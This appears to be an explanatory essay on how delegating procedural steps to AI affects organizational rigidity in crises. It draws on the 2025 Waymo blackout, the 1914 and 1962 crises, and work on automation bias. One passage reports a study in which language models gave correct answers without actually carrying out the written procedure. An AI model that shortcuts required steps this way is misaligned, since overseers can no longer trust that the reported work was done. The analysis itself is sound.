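# Rigid and adaptable procedures in organizations that delegate to AI during crises

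## Routines, crises and delegation to AI

Organizations respond to emergencies largely with procedures they prepared beforehand, and many now delegate steps in those procedures to AI systems. This works best when the emergency resembles the one they planned for. A power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, is a small example of what can happen otherwise.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. In some cases a car would also request confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to cross, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) traces this step to the company's caution during its early deployment; the step had worked well enough in smaller outages. This time nearly a third of the city lost power. According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities regulator,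 the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above the usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and those that stalled while waiting for an answer were following their instructions. The instructions depended on someone answering promptly, which happened only when few cars sent requests at once. The same surge in requests slowed answers on Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA) in its report on a later city hearing.

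### The basic terms

A routine is a repeated pattern of action involving several people or systems, whether or not anyone has written it down, such as the exchange between a waiting car and the remote staff. A standard operating procedure is a routine written down as steps to follow when a given kind of case arises. An organization's repertoire is the set of routines it can carry out at short notice. Recalling cars to the depot was in Waymo's repertoire on December 20, since the company had already begun doing it at about 3 p.m. for a different reason, a loss of power at its own buildings.

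A crisis is a situation with high stakes, little time and features that existing procedures did not foresee. The last condition excludes many emergencies, such as house fires, which fire brigades have drilled for. Crises tend to produce exceptions, cases in which following the written rule defeats its purpose, as when a rule meant to get cars safely through intersections leaves them blocking intersections. The organization then has to improvise, which means devising a response while carrying it out, usually by recombining routines it already knows. Rigidity is an organization's inability to change or stop a procedure that no longer fits the case. Waymo showed some rigidity, but not much, since less than an hour passed between the surge and the suspension.

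### Why organizations need routines

Organizations would not necessarily do better with fewer procedures. *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, by Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, traces the usual defense of routines to mid-century American organization theorists. Herbert Simon argued in 1947 that routines save time and attention. He and James March later described them as fixed responses to a defined stimulus, which people can follow without searching for options. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter added in 1982 that routines store knowledge, because organizations retain know-how by using it, and that they act as truces between members whose interests conflict. A manager who changes a routine may therefore reopen a dispute that the old version had settled.

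Coordination is the other large benefit. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, explained it with a football team. The eleven players cannot each do what they think best or wait for the quarterback to direct them individually. The quarterback calls a rehearsed play, and each player has to run the part it assigns.

Allison also argued that, with talent, time and resources held fixed, a suitable procedure gives better results on average across all cases than treating each case individually. However, it can do badly on particular cases, especially those with unusual features. An organization that judges its procedures by their average results may not notice this weakness until an unusual case matters a great deal.

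### Allison's organizational process model

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, built a general account of government action on these ideas. In his Model II, or organizational process model, a government's actions in a crisis are the output of large organizations following their routines. He developed the model using the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and briefly applied it to the mobilizations of 1914.

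The reasoning starts from the division of labor. No leader can attend to every part of foreign affairs, so a government assigns diplomacy, defense and intelligence to separate departments. It must also give them the power to carry out their responsibilities, or nothing would get done. Each agency's information, recruits and rewards then shape how it sees problems. Allison pointed to the US Air Force, whose promotion system, training and supporters in Congress made its continual search for new manned bombers predictable.

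Each unit handles its part of a problem by doing what it knows how to do. It prepares for a few standard scenarios and rehearses clusters of procedures, which Allison called programs, for them. The number of programs is always small, and in a particular situation the organization can start one but cannot substantially change it. The Air Force's Tactical Air Command designed planes and trained pilots for combat with enemy aircraft, and continued to do so after supporting ground troops in Vietnam had become the more likely job.

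Leaders therefore choose among options others have prepared. China's leaders could decide to enter the Korean War in 1950 only because they already had a trained, equipped army that could get there. The organizations below them also shape what leaders know and when they know it. Allison granted that intervention from the top sometimes works, but thought leaders "can substantially disturb, but not substantially control" what large organizations do.

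Allison's rule of inference is that an organization's behavior is best explained by what it did just before, and best predicts what it will do next. The US Navy at Pearl Harbor had received a war warning and other signals, but on December 7, 1941 it did exactly what it had done the day before. When an organization looks for something new, it searches first near the symptom of the problem and then near its current practice. Dramatic change comes only after major crises, when failure is undeniable, outsiders demand reform and staff resist it less. Waymo's repairs after the blackout were modest. The company added an alert for sudden jumps in confirmation requests and a way to mark a whole district as blacked out, so that cars there would ask for confirmation less often.

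Allison used a game of chess to compare this model, Model II, with two others. An analyst using Model I, the rational-actor model, sees a single player choosing each move to win. An analyst using Model II sees separate organizations each moving their own pieces by routine, and one using Model III, the bargaining model, sees several players with different aims haggling over shared pieces.

Allison presented these claims as tendencies that hold "more or less", and in the journal version Allison (1969) described the case studies as exercises in generating hypotheses rather than testing them. Part of the explanation also depends on human limits. Allison thought procedures stay simple so that many people can learn them easily and apply them without ambiguity. Software loosens that constraint, since a company can update a whole fleet of cars at once. But software alone does not change how an organization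 divides up problems, and leaders still choose from a prepared list.

### How routines change in use

Later researchers who observed routines closely found that they change more than Allison's model suggests. *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change* (Feldman and Pentland, 2003) distinguishes two aspects of any routine. The ostensive aspect is the abstract pattern, such as what people mean by "the hiring process". The performative aspect is each performance of the routine, in which specific people take specific actions at a specific place and time. A routine needs the pattern so that people can recognize and repeat it, and the performances so that anything gets done.

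Feldman and colleagues complain that people persistently mistake the written procedure for the routine. They cite the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's 1983 study of an office that filed documents in triplicate. The procedure had seven clearly defined steps, but in practice the work quickly became complicated, and workers had to use their judgment to make the result look as if they had followed the steps in order.

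Performances of a routine vary, and some of the variations last. *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (Feldman, 2000) describes how people repair a routine that has produced a bad outcome, expand one whose outcome has opened up new possibilities, and strive to do better when the outcome falls short of their ideals. These small adjustments accumulate until the pattern itself changes.

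This need not contradict Allison. His claim is about what an organization can do in one particular situation, whereas Feldman and Pentland focus mainly on what happens over many repetitions, and much of the evidence comes from everyday work such as hiring, pricing and garbage collection. In a crisis, an organization may be able to perform a routine only once. Even then, whoever performs it has some latitude to depart from the pattern, and delegating to AI changes who or what has that latitude.

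### Three degrees of delegation

Delegation means giving an AI system a procedural step that a person used to perform or judge. At the lowest degree of delegation, a decision-support system predicts, diagnoses or recommends, and a person decides. For example, a bank's software estimates the risk that an applicant will default, and a loan officer decides whether to approve the loan.

At a higher degree, the AI carries out steps that a designer has fixed in advance. For instance, it might sort customers' messages into categories so that ordinary code can send each message to the right department. At a still higher degree, an AI agent chooses its own steps, using tools to take a series of actions toward a goal with limited human input. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from the AI company Anthropic, makes the same distinction between "workflows", which follow predefined paths,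 and "agents", which direct their own process. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. The guide also warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, measured the benefits and drawbacks for an organization of fixing the steps of a procedure. In 15,475 trials, four AI language models carried out written procedures from 13 business domains. In some trials, the model received the whole procedure at the start and decided how to work through it. In the others, a server released each step only after the model had reported on the previous one. Stepwise release raised the share of trials in which the model used at least half of the expected tools from 76–95 percent, depending on the model, to 95–99 percent.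 It also nearly eliminated correct answers reached without carrying out the procedure. In one domain, checks on business customers, such answers had made up 31 to 49 percent of all correct answers.

The effect on accuracy depended on the model. The smallest gained 6.5 percentage points, counting only answers for which it had followed the procedure, while the three more capable models lost between 2.5 and 4.7 points of raw accuracy. Schabert and Peters point out that a model confined to the current step cannot look ahead or compensate for a mistake in the procedure itself. The gain in adherence is less clear-cut than it looks, partly because the server enforces the sequence and partly because two of the models did slightly worse under stepwise release when the test required every expected tool. More important for crises, the procedures were written to handle the tasks in the trials, so the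 results do not show how either arrangement would perform in a case that nobody foresaw.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has a finer scale, with five levels that differ in the user's role. A "collaborator" can take over the agent's work at any point. An "approver" hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission for something consequential, and an "observer" has activity logs and an emergency off switch. One scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, reserves the word "agent" for fully autonomous AI, although most systems called agents are not fully autonomous. Real systems also combine different degrees of autonomy. Waymo's cars choose their own path through traffic, but at some unlit traffic lights they had to stop and wait for a person.

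### The dispute

Observers disagree about how delegating to AI affects an organization in a crisis. Some argue that AI makes procedures more rigid, so they are harder to change or stop when they no longer fit. Others argue that AI makes procedures adaptable because it can adjust them to the case at hand. A third view is that the effect depends mostly on how the organization is designed, meaning who holds authority, who reviews the outcomes, and where people stand in the process. Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether AI can handle cases the procedure's designers did not foresee, whether people keep the skill and authority to override it, and whether linked automated systems leave them time to do so.

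## What routines did to leaders in 1914 and 1962

The worry that prepared procedures can trap leaders comes largely from two crises, the outbreak of the First World War and the Soviet deployment of nuclear missiles in Cuba. In each, a head of state asked for something his armed forces had not prepared, and a senior officer told him it was impossible or too uncertain to promise. Historians have since revised both stories.

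### Mobilizing by railway

On June 28, 1914, an assassin in Sarajevo killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, debated its response for more than three weeks, secured a promise of German support and sent Serbia a harsh ultimatum. It declared war on July 28. Russia regarded itself as Serbia's protector and had an alliance with France, so a Balkan war could easily draw in the rest of the continent.

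The continental armies kept only part of their strength in uniform. Before a state could fight, it had to mobilize by calling up reservists, equipping them and carrying them to the frontier by rail. *A Popular History of The Great War* describes small groups of German reservists walking from their villages to stations where every sergeant had a timetable, and a countryside that looked empty by the fifth day.

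Such a plan is hard to change because its parts share equipment. A train needs a locomotive, a crew, carriages, a free stretch of track and a station with room to unload horses and guns, and then it has to go back for the next unit. Suppose an army corps fills 140 trains and its line can carry 50 a day, so the move takes almost three days. If the commander decides after the first day to send the corps elsewhere, 50 trains have already left for the old destination and the other 90 have no reserved track on the new route. Giving them track delays other units, whose carriages then return late for the units after them. Food and ammunition travel separately, so a diverted corps may arrive without either. Planners can solve these problems, but only by recalculating every movement that shares a line or a carriage with the one they changed.

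How much a change of plan disrupted mobilization depended on when it came. Austria-Hungary had one deployment plan for a war with Serbia alone and another for a war that included Russia. Its chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, had repeatedly said that he needed to know by the fifth day of mobilization which war it was. Until then, according to Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*, he could stop or reroute the transports without losing much time.

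Each country's war plan also put pressure on its rivals. Germany hoped to defeat France before Russia was ready, so a Russian head start endangered the whole German plan. The French chief of staff, Joseph Joffre, warned the cabinet on July 31 that every day's delay would mean losing 15 to 20 kilometers of territory (Herwig 2011, *“Military Doomsday Machine”?*).

### Russia's partial mobilization

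By mobilizing only the forces meant for the Austrian front, Russia's leaders hoped to threaten Austria-Hungary without provoking Germany. Moltke, Germany's chief of staff, wrote to the chancellor on July 29 that twelve Russian corps were preparing in the districts of Kiev, Odessa and Moscow, compared with eight Austrian corps facing Serbia (*The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, 1914).

Russia's generals objected to a partial mobilization. In a conversation reproduced in *Russian mobilization*, one speaker reports that a council of senior officers concluded it would dislocate "the entire machinery of general mobilization". If Germany entered the war the day after Russia moved the thirteen corps intended for Austria, Russia would be unable to defend its frontiers in Poland and East Prussia. The railways and the staff could not run two incompatible schedules at once.

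Tsar Nicholas II did order a partial mobilization, so Allison's conclusion that he could choose only full mobilization or none is too strong. On the evening of July 29, minutes before officials were due to send out a general order, a messenger from the tsar told them to replace it with a partial one. Nicholas wanted to see how the German emperor, Wilhelm II, would answer his latest telegram. His advisers then talked him into general mobilization. Russia could begin a partial mobilization, but it could not then be ready for Germany a few days later. The officers who explained this to the tsar were also pressing for war, according to Herwig, which gave them a reason to present the difficulty as absolute.

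### The Kaiser's request

Germany's war plan, adapted from one by former chief of staff Alfred von Schlieffen, called for most of the army to defeat France in the west and then move east against Russia. Military Wiki notes that by 1914 the army had given up its only alternative, a deployment against Russia alone. In German History in Documents and Images' *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)* (1914), Kaiser Wilhelm used a single sentence to order the army and navy to make ready "in accordance with the mobilization plans".

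On the same day, Wilhelm's ambassador in London reported that Britain might stay neutral and keep France out of the war as well. Wilhelm asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. In HistoryNet's account, Moltke replied that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised." He said the arrangements had taken a year, and without them the troops would arrive as a disorganized mob with no supplies. Wilhelm told him that his uncle, the field marshal who had beaten France in 1871, would have given a different answer.

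Wilhelm could still stop part of the plan. According to Historydraft's *Wrong Information*, he held back the march into Luxembourg until a telegram from King George V made clear there had been a misunderstanding, and then told Moltke to do as he wanted. The British offer fell through so quickly that nobody learned what the general staff could have done if the Kaiser had insisted. The staff might, for instance, have kept the western armies on the defensive while it worked out new timetables.

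Moltke's answer is therefore weaker evidence of technical impossibility than it first appears. According to HistoryNet, he did not mention that the staff had also drawn up a plan for an attack in the east. That fits with Military Wiki's account if the eastern plan was out of date. The staff had stopped updating it in 1913, so Germany had the documents but no working timetables, and an organization soon loses the ability to carry out a routine it does not maintain. Moltke was also not a neutral adviser. Two months before the war he had said, "We are ready, and the sooner the better," according to DW's *Helmuth von Moltke* (2014). Annika Mombauer's *Military decision-making in Wilhelmine Germany* describes the Kaiser's power over the army as extensive and almost unchecked, but that power did not help him judge whether Moltke was right about the trains.

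### Whether the timetables caused the war

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor went furthest, writing in 1963 that railway timetables had imposed the war on Europe's statesmen. Herwig calls the timetable argument "specious". He and the sociologist Richard Hamilton had edited a collection in which eleven scholars examined how each country decided whether to go to war. The scholars found that a group of five to ten people usually chose war, knowing it was dangerous, because they feared for their country's power and prestige. Generals everywhere asked for mobilization, but they got it only after the politicians had made up their minds. Conrad had urged war for years, presumably with plans ready each time, and the government in Vienna had always turned him down.

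Herwig's argument is persuasive about who made the decision, but it does not settle which options the decision-makers had, which was Allison's subject. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than Herwig's tone suggests. Herwig grants that mobilization was critical and that any general staff that relaxed its schedule would have been at a disadvantage. Joffre's warning about lost territory gave the French cabinet a reason to hurry, even though the cabinet made the decision.

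Railway timetables can explain only a short part of the crisis. They did not oblige Austria-Hungary to send its ultimatum or Germany to promise support. They mattered mainly between July 29 and August 1, when Nicholas and Wilhelm each hesitated and their advisers persuaded them to go ahead. By then, earlier choices had made war likely.

Hamilton, in *War Planning*, also disputes that the plans were fixed scripts. The French were on their seventeenth plan, the Russians used a modified version of Mobilization Schedule 19A, and anxious officials made major changes at the last minute. Austria-Hungary made a large change even after the fighting had started. It had invaded Serbia, but when the Russians arrived sooner than expected in Galicia, in the northeast of the empire, it broke off the Serbian campaign with Serbia undefeated and moved its armies to meet them. It lost a third of its forces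 in the offensive that followed, a loss Hamilton attributes to hopeless mismanagement.

Europe had been through dangerous crises in 1905–06, 1908–09, 1911 and 1912–13 without a general war. Levy and Vasquez argue in *The Outbreak of the First World War* that a good explanation of 1914 has to show why the same conditions did not produce war earlier. Railway-based mobilization plans existed throughout that decade, so they cannot be the whole answer. Levy and Vasquez also caution that a case is a poor test of a theory it helped shape, and that the war helped inspire many theories of conflict, including theories about rigid organizational routines. The same caution applies to Allison's work on the 1962 crisis.

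The historian Francis Gavin takes a middle position in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*. He reports that later scholarship has challenged the older picture of an accidental war driven by strict mobilization schedules, and concludes that political rivalries caused the war. But he also describes railways as a rigid capability, hard to redirect once a strategy is under way. They also shortened the time for decisions when governments had few means of conferring with rivals, allies or even their own generals. Gavin thinks better institutions might have kept the crisis from escalating, even with the rivalries unresolved.

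### How the missiles came to light

The second case ended without a war. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, and on October 14 an American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites. President John F. Kennedy spent a week weighing responses with a small group of advisers called the ExCom. On October 22 he announced a naval blockade, and six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Allison reconstructed what the organizations below Kennedy did before and during those weeks.

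In 1962, Soviet construction crews helped reveal the secret deployment of strategic missiles in Cuba by laying out anti-aircraft missile sites in the western part of the island in a trapezoid. A US intelligence officer, Colonel Wright, recognized the shape from photographs of sites that protected strategic missiles in the Soviet Union. Bendor and Hammond (1992) note in *Rethinking Allison's Models* that the Soviets may have had sound engineering reasons for this pattern. The layout shows that the crews followed a standard design, but not whether anyone considered changing it for secrecy.

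American intelligence reports moved slowly. A CIA agent in Cuba saw the rear of a strategic missile on September 12, but his report didn't reach headquarters until September 21. On September 19, the government's top intelligence board had concluded that the Soviets would not send offensive missiles. Another report, that Fidel Castro's pilot had boasted of atomic weapons after a night of drinking, was still in Florida while staff checked it against thousands of refugee stories. Such checks helped screen out false reports, which had filled a five-inch-thick CIA file in 1959, before any Soviet weapons had arrived. Allison thought the board's conclusion was reasonable given the information the analysts had.

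A safety rule narrowed the search. After China shot down a Taiwanese-operated U-2 on September 9, the committee that approved flights feared that losing another would end the program. It told pilots to look into Cuba from the edges where possible and to concentrate on the eastern half, because anti-aircraft sites were nearing completion in the west, where the missiles were. On October 4 the committee finally agreed to a flight over the west, but the State Department asked for less risky alternatives, and the Air Force and the CIA fought over whose pilot should fly. They settled on Air Force pilots in CIA planes, and the pilots had to be trained first. The successful flight took place ten days after the committee agreed to it.

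Timing mattered because it determined how long the ExCom could deliberate. Kennedy later speculated that with less time he would probably not have chosen "as prudently as we finally did".

### The air strike and the blockade

Most of the ExCom, including Kennedy, initially favored a "surgical" air strike on the missile sites alone. They left the details to the Air Force, which started from its existing contingency plans for dealing with Castro. Its plan covered the missile sites, storage depots, airports and the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo, and called for at least 500 sorties. Advisers were repeatedly bewildered by its size. On October 21 Kennedy asked again about a smaller strike, and General Walter Sweeney told him that the Air Force could not promise to destroy more than 90 percent of the missiles.

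Allison found that no careful study lay behind this answer. Air Force planners had put the missiles in a planning manual's "mobile" category, assumed that the Soviets might move them, and ruled out a surgical strike. The strike was therefore off the list of options during the week in which Kennedy chose the blockade. It returned after civilian experts found, in the second week, that moving and reassembling the missiles would take six days. A better estimate might not have changed Kennedy's choice, because the moral objection to a surprise attack also counted against the strike, and his advisers might well have been wrong to want it. But as in Moltke's interview with the Kaiser, a leader asked what was feasible and received an answer that came largely from existing plans.

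The Navy had a detailed procedure for the blockade as well. Its ships would signal an approaching vessel to stop, fire across the bow, and then fire into the rudder to cripple the ship without sinking it. Kennedy cared more about giving Khrushchev time to think. When the British ambassador suggested intercepting ships nearer to Cuba, Kennedy agreed and, by the usual account, overruled the Navy.

Allison doubted that the Navy complied. The first ship it boarded, the *Marcula*, was 180 miles northeast of Nassau at the time. From the ship's position and speed, he inferred that the destroyers were still on their original arc, 500 miles from the eastern tip of Cuba. He acknowledged that his account was somewhat speculative. Other evidence shows that political leaders directed the operation closely. The Navy hailed a Soviet tanker, the *Bucharest*, but did not board it, because officials had picked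 a ship that carried no arms for the first contact. The *Marcula* was a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter, so boarding it was less of an affront to Moscow than boarding a Soviet ship would have been.

Control at this level caused friction. On October 24 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, went to the Navy's operations room and asked who would make the first interception, whether Russian speakers were aboard and what would happen if a captain refused to answer questions. Admiral George Anderson waved the manual of Navy regulations at him and said it was all in there. McNamara wanted to know what the Navy would do in that case that day. Anderson suggested that McNamara go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade.

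### Routines outside the leaders' view

Kennedy and McNamara could argue with the Navy about the blockade because they were watching it. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined military activity they were not watching. On October 26 the Air Force went ahead with a test scheduled before the crisis, firing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Crews at the base had fitted other missiles with nuclear warheads as part of the alert, so an observer who knew about the warheads could have mistaken the test for an attack.

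On October 27 Captain Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 from Alaska toward the North Pole to collect traces of Soviet nuclear tests, a routine mission unconnected with Cuba. The northern lights interfered with his navigation by the stars, and he strayed over the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off to protect him. The American fighters carried nuclear-armed air-to-air missiles because the alert had required crews to load them. Maultsby got home safely. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that the Soviet side might easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

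One set of instructions sent a plane toward the pole and another armed the fighters. Each made sense separately, but nobody had planned the combination. Sagan used such cases to compare two theories of safety. The more optimistic one holds that organizations can run hazardous systems almost without accidents if they invest in training, redundancy and a culture of safety. The other, the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, holds that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems with complex interactions and tight coupling, meaning links so direct that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Sagan judged that the nuclear record fit Perrow's theory better than the absence of accidental war would suggest.

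These near misses are ambiguous evidence, because a defender of the safeguards can point out that none of them led to a nuclear explosion. They also differ from the German case, in which Wilhelm knew what his army was doing but could not redirect it. Kennedy could have postponed the missile test or the polar flight with a phone call if anyone had thought to mention them to him.

### What later evidence corrected

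Allison's 1968 paper contains some errors. It names Rudolf Anderson as the pilot of the October 14 U-2 mission, but Major Richard Heyser flew it, and Anderson flew the next day. Declassified CIA records show that bad weather caused part of the final delay, so the quarrel between the agencies deserves less of the blame. The paper also puts the number of Soviet troops in Cuba at 20,000. There were more than 40,000, and they had short-range nuclear weapons, so the invasion that some officials favored would have been far more dangerous than those officials knew.

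Two other corrections matter more to the argument. Allison, like other writers of the time, describes the Soviet ships stopping just short of the blockade line on October 24, while an anxious Kennedy restrained a Navy that might blunder into a clash. Michael Dobbs plotted the ships' positions for *One Minute to Midnight* (2008) and found that Khrushchev had turned the missile-carrying ships around the day before, when they were still hundreds of miles away. Allison also repeats the claim that Kennedy had ordered American missiles out of Turkey before the crisis, a story that later became a favorite example of a bureaucracy ignoring its president. The historian Barton Bernstein showed in 1980 that the evidence for such an order was poor. Kennedy had asked officials to look into removing the missiles, and during the crisis he secretly promised to take them out.

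These findings weaken the claim that subordinates defied the president. They have less effect on the claim that organizations shaped what he knew and which options he had, because they do not change the evidence about the slow reports and the oversized strike plan.

### Simple rules and complex behavior

Bendor and Hammond set aside most questions of historical fact and criticize Allison's reasoning. He inferred simple, predictable behavior from simple rules, and they show that this does not follow. One of their examples is a rule in which each decision depends only on the previous one:

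x(t+1) = 3.7 · x(t) · (1 − x(t))

Starting from 0.4, the rule gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and continues without settling down. Nothing in the rule is random, but an observer who saw only the numbers would probably think it was. They use this example to argue that analysts cannot assume predictable behavior just because the procedures are simple, and do not claim that any agency follows this rule.

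Allison's own chess metaphor also works against his argument. Chess has six kinds of pieces, each with a few permitted moves, yet players will never exhaust the possible games. Similarly, an organization with only a few programs may have a great many ways to combine them. In the blockade, for example, Kennedy varied the place, the timing and the choice of ships while using standard naval procedures for hailing and boarding. Allison's rule that a program cannot change much in a particular situation may be true of each procedure and still understate what leaders can do with several.

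However, complex behavior may not be adaptive. On Maultsby's flight, simple rules produced complicated and unexpected behavior, which made the crisis harder to control. Bendor and Hammond's argument counts against Allison's confidence in prediction, but whether the unpredicted behavior suits the situation depends on who is combining the routines and whether they can see the result.

Bendor and Hammond also dispute that an organization must be as limited as its members. It can divide a problem among many people who work simultaneously, or have several people attempt the same task. The Navy's Polaris missile program had several teams develop the same key component independently. If each of n teams has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Three teams with a 60 percent chance each would give the program about a 94 percent chance. The formula applies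 only if the teams' failures are independent, which they aren't when the teams rely on the same mistaken assumption.

Their last objection is that Allison compared real organizations with a perfectly rational decision-maker, a standard that makes almost any routine look clumsy. Simon compared them with individuals of limited attention, and by that standard the same routines look helpful. Bendor and Hammond ask how well the United States could have gathered intelligence on the missiles or conducted the blockade if it had needed to invent every procedure on the spot. It would surely have done worse. Even the plan to invade Cuba could draw on a long-scheduled exercise in which Marines were to land on the Puerto Rican island of Vieques.

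### What survives

Despite these criticisms, the cases still support a modest version of Allison's claim. Routines narrowed the options leaders had at short notice, as with Russia's partial mobilization and Germany's single deployment plan. They slowed information, as in the weeks before the U-2 flight. They also supplied the expert answers about what was feasible, which leaders found hard to check under pressure. Kennedy's advisers took until the second week of the crisis to overturn one such answer, and Wilhelm had only hours.

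The outcomes of the two crises depended a great deal on what the leaders wanted, as well as on routines. Large military organizations ran prepared plans in both, but the 1914 crisis ended in a world war and the 1962 crisis in a negotiated withdrawal. In 1914 enough leaders preferred war to a loss of standing, whereas in 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev were both looking for a way out.

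## The view that AI hardens procedures

Some scholars expect AI to make expert answers like those Moltke and Sweeney gave harder to question, and the plans behind them harder to revise. Much of their concern is about the time between crises. If Allison was right that leaders can do little to change a program once a crisis has begun, an organization needs to correct a bad program beforehand, and one that has stopped learning from its mistakes will still have that program when the next crisis begins.

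Toni Erskine, a scholar of international politics, and the sociologist Jenny Davis have developed this argument in detail for governments deciding whether to go to war. They consider only decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. They expect governments to use these systems at many points, as officials, military leaders and legislators each pass their conclusions upward. They also expect the systems to become part of ordinary procedure, so that leaders could not simply leave them out of a discussion.

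Between 2019 and 2021, American intelligence officers and contractors developed an early system of this kind, Raven Sentry, which looked for links between past violence in Afghanistan and sources such as weather data, news reports and commercial satellite images. It reportedly predicted with 70 percent accuracy when and where insurgents would attack.

### How institutions learn

Erskine and Davis divide institutional learning into two stages. In the first, the organization examines its actions and their consequences and commits itself to change. In the second, it alters its rules, procedures or culture in a way that affects its later conduct even if its members' opinions stay the same.

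Erskine and Davis use the example of Britain's inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Gordon Brown, the prime minister, announced it in 2009. In 2016 its chairman, John Chilcot, reported that Britain had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful alternatives and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. Officials then reviewed how advice moved through the government and how the government could adjust a failing strategy. Erskine and Davis do not claim that the reforms were perfect or will prevent another such war. But the inquiry could reconstruct how ministers had reached their decision, and Erskine and Davis doubt that a similar inquiry could do so if AI had supplied much of the analysis.

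They worry that a state unable to learn will stop responding when others condemn it for an unjustified war, but the four obstacles they describe would affect any organization that has to revise its procedures.

### Deliberation and its records

New systems disrupt deliberation by routing information around people who used to comment on it, and the reviews that were part of the old process lapse. Suppose a foreign ministry, an army staff and an intelligence agency each used to bring an assessment to a committee, where the others could object. A new system merges their data and sends a single forecast straight to the head of government. In a crisis the forecast arrives sooner, but the diplomats may not see it in time to point out that the enemy's troop movements match an annual exercise. If the forecast proves wrong, the committee that would once have investigated will have had no part in making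 it.

Representatives of Rhombus Power, a consultancy that sells AI for national security, favor this reorganization. They argue that the American government designed its procedures for people deliberating around a table and should rebuild them around data.

Erskine and Davis accept that the disruption may be temporary, because organizations can draw new lines of responsibility. That can take years. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, note that a plane first took off from a stationary ship in 1910 but did not land on a moving one until 1917, and navies needed further inventions before aircraft carriers worked properly. They also describe how American officials discussed a coming operation in Yemen on Signal, a commercial messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist because one official's phone had stored a wrong number. No AI was involved, but officials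 had moved a sensitive discussion to a new tool without anyone checking whether it was suitable. The disruption looks like the easiest of the four obstacles to remove, provided that organizations can do so before a crisis.

The next obstacle is that nobody may be able to reconstruct how a system reached its conclusion. Machine-learning models derive their own rules from data, and even their developers often cannot explain a particular output. The organization can file the output and appear to have a good record, but the file does not contain the reasons. Suppose a system rates an attack as 80 percent likely, the government strikes first, and investigators later find no sign that an attack was coming. They cannot tell whether the fault lay in the sensor data, the historical cases or the way the model weighed them, so they do not know what to fix.

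The American air strike plan of 1962 relied on the Air Force's assumption that the Soviet missiles were mobile. Civilian experts could correct this assumption because they could find it. If a model had learned the same assumption from its training data, the experts might not have been able to find it.

Müller and colleagues also point out that bad advice to launch a preemptive strike may never be exposed, because nobody can observe what the enemy would otherwise have done. The failure of a code, by contrast, can come to light because the enemy reads the messages and acts on them. Advice to strike is just as hard to check when it comes from a human analyst, but an opaque system makes the problem worse because people can't judge the advice by examining the reasoning either.

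### Deference and precedent

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it. Researchers have measured it in individuals and teams, but Erskine and Davis suggest that a whole organization can have it too. In the weaker version of this claim, many people at successive levels defer to outputs, and the effects compound. Four reviewers who each have an independent 50 percent chance of catching an error will all miss it only about 6 percent of the time. But if all four trust the output for the same reason, the last three add very little protection.

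In the stronger version of this view, deference to the AI is built into the procedure itself. An organization might give its duty officers ten minutes to check an automated warning. After a year without a false alarm, it cuts the time to two minutes, and later it reassigns the analysts who used to help. When a false alarm comes, even an officer who distrusts the system has too little time to investigate and no analysts to call. Training officers to be more skeptical would not solve this, because they would still lack the means to check the warning.

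Erskine and Davis present this hardening of procedures as a possibility and do not document a case. A human check can also be the rigid part of a procedure, as it was when Waymo cars waited at intersections with dark traffic lights for a person to respond.

The fourth obstacle is that machine learning bases plans on the past. Organizations already resist change, which gives them some stability. A model trained on historical records adds to this resistance because its analysis of the present relies on earlier cases. An option that nobody has tried will rank low among its recommendations or not appear at all. In a crisis, leaders would receive a list of responses that suited earlier crises, with numbers that made the ranking look objective.

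Pattern-matching of this kind can work well when events resemble earlier ones. Rhombus Power says it anticipated Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, using models trained on about ten years of data, a period that included Russia's seizure of Crimea. The Soviet missile deployment to Cuba in 1962 would have been harder to anticipate, because a model trained on earlier Soviet deployments would have had few comparable cases. It might well have concluded, as the intelligence board did without AI, that the Soviets would not send offensive missiles.

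### Standardizing work to suit the machine

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that AI performs best where institutions are already stable. Organizations that adopt AI therefore have a reason to standardize their processes to suit it, and Lindsay sees this as a source of rigidity.

Suppose that military units have always requested spare parts in their own words, often by phoning someone they know. A forecasting system needs requests in fixed categories, so headquarters introduces a form and stops taking calls. The forecasts improve, and most units get their parts sooner. But a unit that needs something the form does not list now has no way to request it, and the clerk who used to sort out odd requests has moved to another job.

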